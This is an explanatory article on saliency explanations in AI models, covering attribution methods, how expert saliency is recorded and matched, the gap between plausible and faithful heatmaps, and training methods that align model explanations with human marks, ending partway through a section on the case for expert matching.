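# Human-Like Saliency Explanations as Evidence of Trustworthy Reasoning in AI Models

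## Saliency explanations and what makes one human-like

A saliency explanation estimates how much each part of a model's input (a pixel, a region or a word) mattered to the model's output, and gives each part a score. For an image, software usually draws the scores as a heatmap, with warm colours over the highest-scoring parts. Heatmaps are popular in medical imaging, where a doctor given only a probability has nothing to check against the picture. An explanation is human-like when its high scores fall on the parts of the input that a human expert would consider important.

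Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, start with a classifier (a model that assigns labels) that reads a chest X-ray and reports cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The software also shows a heatmap whose warm region covers the heart, where a radiologist would look too. They warn readers not to mistake the comfort they take from such a picture for evidence. Developers do cite this kind of overlap in a model's favour. *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier with nine categories, reports that clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and found that 95 corresponded, completely or partly, to the region where they expected the abnormality. All 100 came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the review doesn't show whether heatmaps for its mistakes would have looked worse. In 9 of the 100, the clinicians saw signs that the model had responded to artefacts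 in the image.

The overlap could come from sound reasoning or from a shortcut. A radiologist judges heart size by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest, and the model may have done something similar. It may instead have reacted to pacemaker wires, which run into the heart and are more common in people with heart disease. The heatmap would cover much the same area either way. How much the overlap can prove depends on how the software computed the scores and on what the radiologist's marks record.

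### How attribution methods produce the scores

An attribution method is the procedure that computes the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the main families of these methods into a common notation. Here, $x$ is the input, $x_i$ is its $i$-th part, and $f(x)$ is the raw score the model gives to one label, such as "cardiomegaly", before it turns scores into probabilities.

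The simplest method takes the gradient of that score with respect to the input:

$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used input gradients to make saliency maps for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. A pixel gets a high value if a tiny change to it would change the label's score a lot. Calculating the gradients takes only one backward pass through the network, but they measure only the effect of small changes. If the model's score has levelled off, so that small changes to the heart no longer move it, the heart's pixels get gradients near zero even though erasing the heart would change the answer.

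*Grad-CAM* (2016), short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works deeper inside the network. By the last convolutional layer the network has reduced the image to a stack of small grids $A^k$, the feature maps, each of which records where one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the label's score over the grid's $Z$ positions, adds the weighted grids together, and sets negative values to zero (the function ReLU does this last step):

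$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The software then stretches the result to the size of the image. The grid can be as coarse as 7 × 7 cells, as in the chest X-ray networks tested in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026). Grad-CAM heatmaps therefore look like soft blobs and cannot trace the edge of a small lesion.

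Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a patch $p$ of the image, often with grey, runs the model again, and records the drop:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the technique for image classifiers. Of the methods here, it comes closest to an experiment on the model, because it changes the input and measures how the output changes. It requires one run per patch, so Sadanandan and Behzadan, who divided each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid, needed 256 runs. The model's training data included no X-rays with grey squares on them, so the square itself may cause part of the drop.

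SHAP borrows from the theory of cooperative games, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the $d$ parts of the input, and $v(S)$ stands for the model's output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. The score of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change from adding part $i$ to the set $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the parts are added in random order, so the score is the average change from adding $i$. Occlusion computes only the term in which $S$ contains every other part. The full sum needs $2^d$ sets, which becomes infeasible beyond about 20 parts, so practical versions of SHAP for large inputs approximate the score, for example by sampling sets.

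The formula doesn't specify what it means for a part to be absent. For example, a model might multiply two features, $f = x_1 x_2$, with both equal to 1. If absent means 0 for both, neither feature changes the output alone, and each gets a score of ½. If the reference input is (1, 0) instead, the first feature already has its value of 1, so the second gets all the credit. The model and its output are the same in both calculations. Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases like this that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Two heatmaps of the same X-ray can therefore differ without either being wrong, so there may be no single answer to how closely a model matches an expert.

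### What expert saliency records

Expert saliency is a record of which parts of an input human experts treat as important. Researchers collect it in several ways, and the records do not all mean the same thing.

In medical imaging, the usual form is a box or exact contour that a radiologist draws around a finding. This outline shows where the finding is but not what persuaded the radiologist, who may have compared the two lungs or noticed a displaced windpipe well outside the outline. How the outlines are made also matters. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, comes with 984 boxes, and Qiu notes that a single radiologist drew each one after seeing the name of the finding, which a program had extracted from the written report. The radiologist was therefore locating a finding that had already been named. Other collections use the consensus of several readers.

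For text, annotators highlight the words that support a label. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) compared six such datasets and found that the highlights depend heavily on the instructions. For one set of Wikipedia comments, annotators had to mark every personal attack, so civil comments have almost no highlights because the evidence for their label is the absence of attacks. For a set of film reviews, annotators didn't have to find all the evidence, and they highlighted about 11% of the words. A model that used valid evidence they had left unmarked would score lower on agreement with the highlights.

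Mouse-controlled deblurring is less deliberate than marking regions but more deliberate than looking. A participant sees a blurred picture and a question, and sharpens small areas with the mouse until the answer is clear. The record shows which areas the person sharpened and in what order, but it leaves out anything they could make out through the blur.

Eye tracking uses a fast camera to follow a person's gaze, and researchers turn the recording into a map of how long the eyes rested on each place. The method is attractive because nobody has to decide what to mark. But radiologists also look at healthy lung to rule things out, and a long look may mean an area was important or only that it was confusing. A gaze map and an outline drawn on the same X-ray will often differ, and a heatmap could match one but not the other.

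### How researchers measure a match

The match is the measured agreement between a model's saliency explanation and expert saliency. Suppose a heatmap spreads ten units of attribution over an image of ten pixels, and a radiologist's outline encloses four of the pixels. The enclosed pixels score 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.5. Two of the six pixels outside the outline score 1 each, and the other four score 0.25 each.

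Attribution mass is the share of the total score that lies inside the expert region $E$:

$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{i\in E}\phi_i}{\sum_i \phi_i} = \frac{7}{10} = 0.7$$

The pointing game looks only at the single highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if it lies inside the outline. Here the pixel with a score of 3 does, so the heatmap scores a hit; over a whole test set the result is the percentage of hits. Intersection over union compares two sets of pixels, so somebody first has to choose a cut-off that turns the heatmap into a set. If $T$ is the set of the five top pixels, three of them are among the expert's four, and the two sets together contain six different pixels:

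$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|T\cap E|}{|T\cup E|} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5$$

These measures can give conflicting results. If the units are rearranged so that one pixel outside the outline scores 3, the four inside score 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the rest score 0, the mass is still 0.7. But the intersection over union rises to 4/5, and the pointing game now records a miss.

Rank correlation suits expert saliency that comes in degrees, such as viewing time. It asks whether the heatmap and the expert put the parts in the same order. With $n$ parts, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of part $i$, Spearman's coefficient is

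$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If the model and the expert rank four regions in the same order except that the second and third are swapped, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the outline covered 70% of the image, for example, a heatmap spread evenly over the whole image would also have a mass of 0.7. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the share of attribution inside a region by the share of the image that the region covers. An even spread then scores 1, and the ten-pixel example scores 0.7/0.4 = 1.75.

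Intersection over union is also sensitive to box size. Qiu points out that a predicted box $r$ times as large as the expert's cannot score above $1/r$, however well it is centred. On one network, the median Grad-CAM box was 2.8 times the annotated area, which caps its score at about 0.36.

A heatmap can also match because of position alone. Qiu kept the size of the box that each heatmap had produced but moved it, for instance to the centre of the image. For cardiomegaly, a box in a fixed place scored a perfect 1.0, presumably because the heart sits in roughly the same spot on every chest X-ray. The reassuring heatmap on the heart from the start is therefore about the easiest match to get in chest radiography. Agreement on a small nodule, which can be anywhere in the lungs, would be stronger evidence.

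Agreement among human experts is a sensible upper benchmark for saliency maps. On a set of 520 findings that radiologists had also located, Chapagai and colleagues found that the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline in 57.5% of cases for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). The point that radiologists marked as most representative fell inside in 88.8% of cases. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports much higher model scores on a different task, with a pointing-game score of 0.91 and an intersection over union of 0.72 against radiologists' outlines of lung lesions. The images and outlines differ too much for a direct comparison, so the gap is not a ranking of how well the models reason.

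### Plausible, faithful and trustworthy

Agreement with expert saliency is a measure of plausibility, which is how far an explanation matches what people expect or the reason they would give themselves. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how far an explanation reflects the model's reliance, meaning what its output in fact depended on. Researchers test reliance by changing or removing parts of the input. Reliance is a property of the model and is the same whether or not anyone produces an explanation.

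An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes how a heatmap can highlight a lesion, suggesting that the model focused there, even though altering the highlighted region hardly changes the prediction. In a text example, a fact-checking dataset pairs a passage about the album *No Way Out* with the claim that the album was released in 1997, and the human highlights leave out the album's title. When Carton and colleagues gave a model only the highlighted words, the probability it assigned to its original answer fell by 0.995. An explanation identical to the human highlights would therefore omit words that this model needed for its prediction.

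A saliency map can also be faithful but implausible. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a paper on explaining models that answer questions about images, describes a case in which people looked at the players on a sports court while the map highlighted the court's surface and lines. The model answered correctly. If the map accurately shows what the model used, it is faithful, but it would score lower on a measure based on human attention because it doesn't match where people looked.

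Court lines can be good evidence, unlike a shortcut. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a model can learn to rely on the marker and score well until someone uses the model elsewhere. A faithful heatmap of that model would highlight the corner, which would be useful because people could see that the corner is irrelevant to the task.

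Some shortcuts are less visible. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained on a well-known set of brain MRI scans. According to earlier research, cues outside the tumour are enough to predict its type in these scans, and some of those cues come from how the dataset's makers selected slices of the brain. The classifiers recognised pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, but the peak of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. Akter and colleagues do not conclude that the models used the other cues, since a heatmap that peaks outside the tumour may be unfaithful. High accuracy doesn't show which cues the models used either, because a shortcut also produces high accuracy as long as it still predicts the tumour type.

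Trustworthy reasoning, then, means basing outputs on evidence relevant to the task, and continuing to do so when irrelevant cues change. A model that relies on court lines could meet this standard despite a poor match, and one that relies on pacemaker wires could fail it despite an excellent match. People disagree about how often such cases arise and how much a match should count in a model's favour when nobody has ruled such cases out.

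Some argue that a match between a model's saliency explanations and where experts look is evidence of sound reasoning, since the model has probably learned to use the same evidence as the experts. Sceptics reply that a match shows only that the explanation is plausible, because a heatmap can highlight the right areas whatever the model relied on. Others accept a match as evidence only if separate tests have first shown that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relied on.

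## How models are trained to match expert saliency

A model's heatmaps may highlight the regions experts look at without being trained to, but developers can also train for this match. Explanation-guided training supplements the usual labels with human annotations of which parts of the input matter. A chest X-ray, for example, might come with both the label "cardiomegaly" and an outline of the heart. Papers also call this method explanation regularisation, explanation-guided learning or saliency-based training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) reasoned in *Right for the Right Reasons* that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, then constraining them to fit domain knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. Researchers have since constrained explanations in several ways, and some have altered the input instead.

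### The general objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, written $\theta$, to make a task loss small. For a classifier the task loss is usually cross-entropy, which is $-\log$ of the probability the model gives to the correct label $y$. Explanation-guided training adds a second term:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}\big(p_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}\big(\phi_\theta(x), e\big)$$

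Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's probabilities for input $x$, $\phi_\theta(x)$ is its saliency explanation, which changes with the weights $\theta$, and $e$ is the expert saliency for the same input. The explanation loss $L_{\text{expl}}$ grows as the two saliency maps diverge, and a loss of this kind is called an alignment loss. A larger $\lambda$ allows more task loss in exchange for a closer match. Training is ordinary at $\lambda = 0$, while at a very large $\lambda$ the model fits the expert saliency at the expense of the labels. No value is right in general, because the two losses have different units. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments because it gave the two terms similar sizes.

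Training lowers the total loss by gradient descent. Software computes how the loss would change with each weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The explanation loss, including the attribution method inside it, must therefore have a useful derivative with respect to the weights. Intersection over union does not, because a tiny change in a weight usually moves no pixel across the cut-off, so the derivative is zero and gives no direction. The pointing game has the same problem. Researchers train on smoother measures, such as squared differences between maps, and keep the other two for evaluation.

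If the explanation is an input gradient, training requires the derivative of a derivative, $\nabla_\theta \nabla_x f$. Standard software can compute it with extra computation. Occlusion and SHAP are harder because they require many runs of the model for every image at every training step. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, built differentiable versions of SHAP and of methods that remove one region at a time, and compared them with gradients using similar amounts of computation. To their surprise, the plain input gradient worked best for training.

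### Penalising gradients outside the marks

Ross and colleagues asked annotators for the reverse of an outline. Their mask $A$ has the value 1 at each part of the input that should be irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. For one input with $K$ possible labels, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{expl}} = \sum_{d}\Big(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\Big)^2$$

The derivative measures how much a small change to part $d$ would change the sum of the log probabilities over the labels. Multiplying by $A_d$ removes the parts that may matter from the penalty, and squaring penalizes any remaining sensitivity, whatever its sign. The penalty never rewards large gradients in the relevant region. Ross and colleagues considered such a reward but rejected it, because a model that is far from changing its answer should have small gradients even on good evidence, and nobody knows in advance how large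 they should be.

They also preferred a penalty to deleting the irrelevant parts, since annotators make mistakes and a penalty leaves the model some room to use a part that they wrongly ruled out. The penalty disappears when the mask is all zeros, so a dataset can mix annotated and unannotated images. A mask of all ones reduces the model's sensitivity to every part of the image. Earlier research had found that this can improve performance on new data without any human marks, so an improvement after training with human marks need not come from where the marks were.

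One training step on one image, with invented numbers, shows how the two losses conflict. The model has two inputs: $x_1$, the width of the heart relative to the chest, and $x_2$, a hospital's marker in the corner. Both equal 1, and the correct label is cardiomegaly. The score is $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with weights $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 1.5$, and the probability of cardiomegaly is $1/(1+e^{-f})$. A radiologist has outlined the heart, so the marker counts as irrelevant. To keep the arithmetic short, the penalty uses the gradient of $f$ instead of the gradient of the log probabilities.

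1. The score is 2.0, the probability 0.881, and the task loss $-\ln 0.881 = 0.127$.
2. The input gradients are the weights themselves, 0.5 for the heart and 1.5 for the marker. Three quarters of the saliency falls on the marker.
3. The explanation loss is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it adds 0.225, for a total of 0.352.
4. The task loss has a derivative of −0.119 for each weight, so on its own it would raise both. The penalty adds $2\lambda w_2 = 0.3$ to the derivative for the marker's weight, which becomes 0.181.
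5. With a step size of 0.5, the heart's weight rises to 0.56 and the marker's falls to 1.41.

The total loss is now 0.329. Without the penalty, the marker's weight would have risen to 1.56, because the marker helped predict the label. With the penalty, the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.881 to 0.878. Repeated over many images, such steps make the model rely on the heart instead of the marker, provided that the heart is enough to predict the label.

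In this tiny model, the gradient equals the model's reliance on the marker, because erasing the marker changes the score by exactly $w_2$. In a deep network the two can differ, because training could make the score insensitive to small changes around the marker's present value even though erasing the marker would still change the answer.

### Ranking regions as people do

Models that answer questions about pictures have a shortcut that never touches the picture. Asked what colour some bananas are, a model can answer "yellow" because that answer was common in training. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to correct this with maps from mouse-controlled deblurring. Their method, HINT, works on the boxes that an object detector draws around things in the image. For each box $r$ it computes a human score from the average map value inside and outside the box:

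$$s_r = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(r)}{E_{\text{in}}(r) + E_{\text{out}}(r)}$$

The model's score for the box, $g_r$, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the box. HINT uses the correct answer even when the model scores a different one higher, because it is unclear what would count as the right evidence for a wrong answer.

Human scores lie between 0 and 1, while gradients have no fixed range, so HINT compares only the order. It finds every pair of boxes that the model ranks differently from the human map and adds up the gaps:

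$$L_{\text{expl}} = \sum_{(r',\,r)\ \text{misranked}} \big|g_{r'} - g_r\big|$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people rank the bananas first, the table second and the window third, and that the model scores them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The bananas should score highest, but they score 0.3 below the table and 0.2 below the window, so the loss is 0.5. The table and the window are in the right order, so that pair adds nothing to the loss.

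Many such models also compute attention weights, which control how much each box contributes to later layers. Earlier researchers had trained these weights to resemble human maps. Selvaraju and colleagues found that this made the attention more human-like but didn't reduce the dependence on language habits. The later layers could still produce an answer without using the boxes that the attention had selected. The HINT loss instead uses the gradient of the answer with respect to each box, so it affects every layer between the two.

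Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, thought a full ranking demanded too much. They select a small set $I$ of objects that probably includes the important one. If $S(a, v)$ is the gradient-based sensitivity of answer $a$ to object $v$, the first part of their loss for the correct answer is

$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{i \in I} \sum_{j \notin I} \max\big(S(a, v_j) - S(a, v_i),\, 0\big)$$

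The loss is zero when at least one object in the set matters as much as or more than every object outside it. This tolerates rough annotation but can also leave errors unpenalized. In the invented example, the loss would be zero if the set included both the bananas and the table, because the table already scores higher than the window.

The second part deals with wrong answers. Wu and Mooney give the example of a man eating a banana. Their baseline model answered "hot dog", a more common answer in training, and the banana was the most influential region for that answer too. A heatmap for the wrong answer would have looked perfectly sensible. Their method takes the object $v^*$ in the set that most influences the correct answer $a^*$, and up to five wrong answers $B$ that the model ranks above it, and adds

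$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a \in B} w(a)\,\big(S(a, v^*) - S(a^*, v^*)\big)$$

The weight $w(a)$ is small for near-synonyms such as "cow" and "cattle". Minimising this term makes the banana in the image count as evidence for "banana" and against "hot dog". This makes the explanation specific to an answer, which matching human attention alone does not do.

### Matching class activation maps to human drawings

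Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021), in *CYBORG*, worked on telling photographs of faces from computer-generated ones. They chose class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that suits networks whose last step is a single layer of weights on the feature maps. If $A^1, \dots, A^N$ are the last feature maps and $w_k^{(c)}$ is the weight that connects map $k$ to label $c$, the explanation is

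$$s^{\text{model}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k^{(c)} A^k$$

CAM takes its weights from the final layer, whereas Grad-CAM computes them with a backward pass. A CAM explanation therefore takes little computation beyond the forward pass that training already requires, and the loss requires no second derivatives.

To make the human map for an image, the researchers averaged the areas that people had highlighted, blurred the result slightly and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. They shrank it to the size of the activation map, which they scaled in the same way, and combined the two in one loss:

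$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\big\|s^{\text{human}} - s^{\text{model}}\big\|^2 - \alpha \log p_y$$

Dividing by $\alpha$ recovers the general objective with $\lambda = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$. The 2021 version fixed $\alpha$ at 0.5, so $\lambda$ was 1.

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, extended the method to chest X-rays and to iris presentation attacks, in which someone shows an iris scanner a printout, a patterned contact lens or an artificial eye. They tried several measures of difference between the maps and twenty values of $\alpha$, and picked the combination that did best on validation data. The best values of $\alpha$ were 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 for faces, depending on the network, and between 0.55 and 0.85 for irises and X-rays. The measure of difference also varied, so these values are not strictly comparable, but a developer evidently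 can't reuse one task's setting for another.

The loss covers only the map for the correct label. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, object that a choice between two labels depends on the difference between their scores. Each score is in effect the sum of that label's activation map, so a region that is equally strong in both maps cancels out, however bright it looks. They were also responding to earlier evidence that training can make the correct label's map misleading without any loss of accuracy. They tested three replacements:

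- match the difference between the two maps to the human map;
- match the correct label's map to the human map and the wrong label's map to its inverse;
- match the correct label's map to the human map and the wrong label's map to the inverse of the correct one, which leaves the model freer to depart from the annotators.

Piland and colleagues subtract the maps before scaling them. The order matters because scaling by $(s - \min s)/(\max s - \min s)$ removes a map's strength and keeps only its shape. A map with values from 1.00 to 1.01 can come out identical to one with values from 0 to 100. The original loss can therefore be small even when the region people marked adds barely more to the score than the rest of the image. None of the three replacements beat the original on chest X-rays, though two did clearly better on faces.

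### Pretraining on radiologists' gaze

Two systems from 2026 use gaze earlier, in pretraining, the stage when a model learns general skills before developers adapt it to a task. *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes GazeX, a 2-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text. The researchers used 3,032 recordings of five radiologists who dictated their findings while a camera tracked their eyes. For each spoken finding, the software takes the fixations from the preceding 2.5 seconds, turns them into a heatmap and groups them into clusters. It then builds a short video in which the clusters appear on the X-ray in the order the radiologist looked at them.

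GazeX trains on three tasks with this material. It predicts the clusters for a given finding, including each cluster's centre and bounding box. It learns from the videos to follow the order in which a radiologist inspects an X-ray. It also learns to put shuffled video frames back in order. The target is fairly imprecise, since the radiologists' own scan paths correlated at only 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically when they read the same X-rays.

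Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like Radiologists*, use gaze to tie words to places. Their system, CoGaze, divides the X-ray into patches and computes how similar its internal representation of each patch is to that of a passage the radiologist spoke. It turns the similarities into a distribution $S$ that adds up to 1 over the patches. The gaze recorded for the same passage gives a second distribution, $G$. The gaze loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average $M = \tfrac12(G+S)$:

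$$\mathrm{JS}(G, S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(G \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(S \,\|\, M)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. CoGaze uses it as a loss in both directions, from passages to patches and the reverse. CoGaze also keeps the gaze map graded, so a patch near a fixation still counts, but less than one at the fixation. Two further losses train the model to pair images with their reports and to recognise diseases.

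GazeX produces boxes as part of its output, like the words of a report, and the similarity map in CoGaze shows which patches resemble a passage. Neither measures how much a patch affected a later diagnosis, so neither system trains an attribution map. A GazeX box that agrees with a radiologist's gaze is a correct prediction of gaze, but whether the diagnosis depended on the contents of the box would still need to be tested.

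### Changing the explanation or changing the input

Ying and colleagues trained models to answer questions about images, using four objectives at once. They write $x_e$ for an input that keeps only the regions people marked as important, and $x_u$ for one that keeps only the rest. To remove a region, they replace the numbers that describe it with a row of −1s.

**Sufficiency** means that the model should give the correct answer from the marked regions alone:

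$$L_{\text{suff}} = -\log p_y(x_e)$$

**Uncertainty** means that it should not favour any answer when it has only the unmarked regions. With $U$ for the distribution that gives every answer the same probability,

$$L_{\text{unc}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(x_u)\big)$$

**Invariance** means that unmarked regions should make no difference to the output. Ying and colleagues wrote this in two ways. One restores a random selection $u'$ of the unmarked regions and compares the outputs. The other penalises the explanation for any score outside the marks, much as Ross and colleagues did:

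$$L_{\text{inv-input}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_e) \,\|\, p(x_{e \cup u'})\big), \qquad L_{\text{inv-expl}} = \sum_{i\ \text{unmarked}} |\phi_i|$$

**Alignment** means that the explanation should resemble the human marks. The measure is cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the scores:

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\cos(\phi, e)$$

The paper prints this loss without the minus sign, which is needed because training minimises the loss. The full VisFIS objective is a weighted sum of the task loss, sufficiency, uncertainty, alignment and the explanation-based form of invariance, which did better than the input-based form in tuning. Ying and colleagues report that the combination improves accuracy, including on test questions whose usual answers differ from those in training.

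Two of these loss terms act on the explanation, and two alter the input. An explanation loss can fall because the model now relies on different evidence, or because its weights have changed in a way that moves the heatmap without changing what the model relies on. Training on altered inputs changes the evidence and scores the model's answer, without using a heatmap. This is close to how researchers test what a model relies on.

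Training on altered inputs can also fail to remove a shortcut. A model might use the hospital's marker when there is one and the width of the heart when there isn't. It would satisfy the sufficiency objective perfectly, because the marker is missing from every $x_e$. The uncertainty objective would penalise this model for answering confidently from the marker alone, and the input-based form of invariance would penalise it too. All these objectives also depend on what replaces the removed parts of the input. A model could learn to recognise a row of −1s and behave as intended only when it finds one.

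A gentler version is rationale-based augmentation by blurring. *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning* (2021) describes blurring each area of an iris image more heavily the fewer annotators marked it, then training a model on the blurred images with an ordinary task loss. Boyd and colleagues concluded from a 2024 comparison that using human marks in the loss worked better than using them to alter the images.

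| Method | What the added training compares | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, Ross and colleagues | Gradients in irrelevant parts, with zero | Explanation |
| Ranking losses, Selvaraju and colleagues; Wu and Mooney | Importance of regions to the model, with their importance to people | Explanation |
| Activation-map losses, Boyd and colleagues; Piland and colleagues | Class activation maps, with human maps | Explanation |
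| Alignment and explanation-based invariance, Ying and colleagues | Saliency scores, with human marks | Explanation |
| Sufficiency, uncertainty and input-based invariance, Ying and colleagues | Answers on altered inputs, with the answers they should give | Input |
| Blurring, *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning* | Answers on blurred images, with the usual labels | Input |
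| GazeX, Lee and colleagues | Predicted gaze regions and their order, with recorded gaze | Output |
| CoGaze, Liu and colleagues | Similarity of patches and spoken words, with recorded gaze | Internal representation |

### What the marks cost

For CYBORG, Boyd and colleagues recruited 363 people online, who each judged about 30 pairs of faces and highlighted the parts of the images that led to their decisions. After discarding annotations from wrong judgements, the researchers had 10,750, covering 1,821 training images. This task did not require experts, but annotating X-rays does, and radiologists' time is scarcer. The recordings used for GazeX cover 2,616 X-rays, or 0.7% of the 377,110 in the public collection from which they came. The usual alternative to collecting human saliency data is to collect more labelled images. Boyd and colleagues estimated in 2024 that matching their results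 this way would take 2.4 times as much data for irises and 6.1 times as much for chest X-rays.

In simple cases, a few annotations can change which features a model uses. Ross and colleagues made a toy dataset of 25-pixel images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without annotations, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made it learn the top-row rule instead, and 50 annotated images were enough if every training batch included some of them. HINT used human attention maps for about 6% of its training data.

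Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure that needs no annotations. It trains a model, records where its gradients are largest, and trains a second model with a penalty on large gradients in those places, which forces it to find another rule. It repeats this until accuracy collapses or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses among a handful of trained models. On the toy data, the procedure found both rules and then found no others.

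Marks can also come from existing material. Wu and Mooney identified the important objects in three ways: from human deblurring maps, from sentences in which people had justified their answers, and from the nouns in the question and answer, which required no extra annotation. The three versions scored 49.1%, 49.5% and 48.5%, respectively, on a test set whose usual answers differed from those in training. Human annotation beyond the ordinary labels therefore raised the score by at most one percentage point.

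Marks that are easier to collect have done less well on irises. *VISER* (Dowling, Piland and colleagues, 2026) kept the CYBORG type of loss and changed only the target map. With gaze from people's first impressions, with stray fixations removed, the detector's miss rate on unfamiliar kinds of attack was about 11 percentage points lower than with no human marks, averaged over seven kinds. With hand annotations or automatic outlines of the iris, the miss rate was 1 to 2.5 points higher than with no human marks.

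The gaze systems of 2026 use a small set of expert recordings with a much larger set of images. Liu and colleagues apply the gaze loss only to the X-rays with gaze data and train the same network on the others with the remaining losses. The trained network needs no gaze data. GazeX, once trained, can produce gaze-like regions for any chest X-ray. Its predicted gaze centres agreed moderately with those of radiologists, with intraclass correlations of 0.62 and 0.65 for the two axes. Using these regions as training marks would therefore add the model's errors to the radiologists' disagreements.

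Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, train a second network, the masker, to produce the marks instead of using human ones. They show that a general-purpose segmentation program is a poor substitute, since it mostly outlined the surroundings when given a picture of dogs. They also prove that masks can be too narrow. Leaving out relevant features can't lower the best achievable expected error, and raises it if those features carry further information. Expert marks can also be too narrow, as with the film reviews whose annotators never tried to highlight all the evidence.

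Their system, ALIGN, updates the masker and the classifier in turn. The masker produces a soft mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1, and its main loss is

$$L_{\text{dist}} = \Big(p_y(x \odot m) - p_y\big(x \odot (1-m)\big) - 1\Big)^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. The loss is smallest when the classifier is sure of the correct label from the masked-in part and gives it almost no probability from the remainder. Two smaller terms keep the mask compact and smooth. The classifier then trains on its task loss plus an alignment loss between its Grad-CAM map and the mask. Hong and colleagues report better accuracy than six other methods on photographs from unfamiliar settings.

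The masker learns what is relevant from the classifier's own outputs, without any expert input. If the classifier relied on a hospital's marker, a small mask over the marker would score well on all three of the masker's loss terms, and the alignment loss would then train the heatmap to stay on the marker.

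## The view that matching experts is evidence of sound reasoning

Supporters of this view argue that a radiologist has learned which shadows on a chest X-ray are relevant to pneumonia and which are incidental. A model that uses the same evidence should keep working when incidental details change, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner. People can't directly observe which evidence a model uses, so supporters rely on its heatmap. If the heatmap highlights the areas a radiologist would look at, they see that as a reason to expect the model to work in other settings.

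In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, Fel (2024) aims for models that are "right for the right reasons". He had found that heatmaps helped real users little in complex cases, and one of his two hypotheses was that the models were at fault and needed to reason more like humans. Lee and colleagues base their case on clinical routine, in which radiologists often read a chest X-ray in a fixed order (airways, breathing, circulation, diaphragm, then external and foreign material) so that they don't overlook anything. A model trained only on images and reports may name a finding without tying it to a region, or may skip the lower lungs, where early fluid can show.

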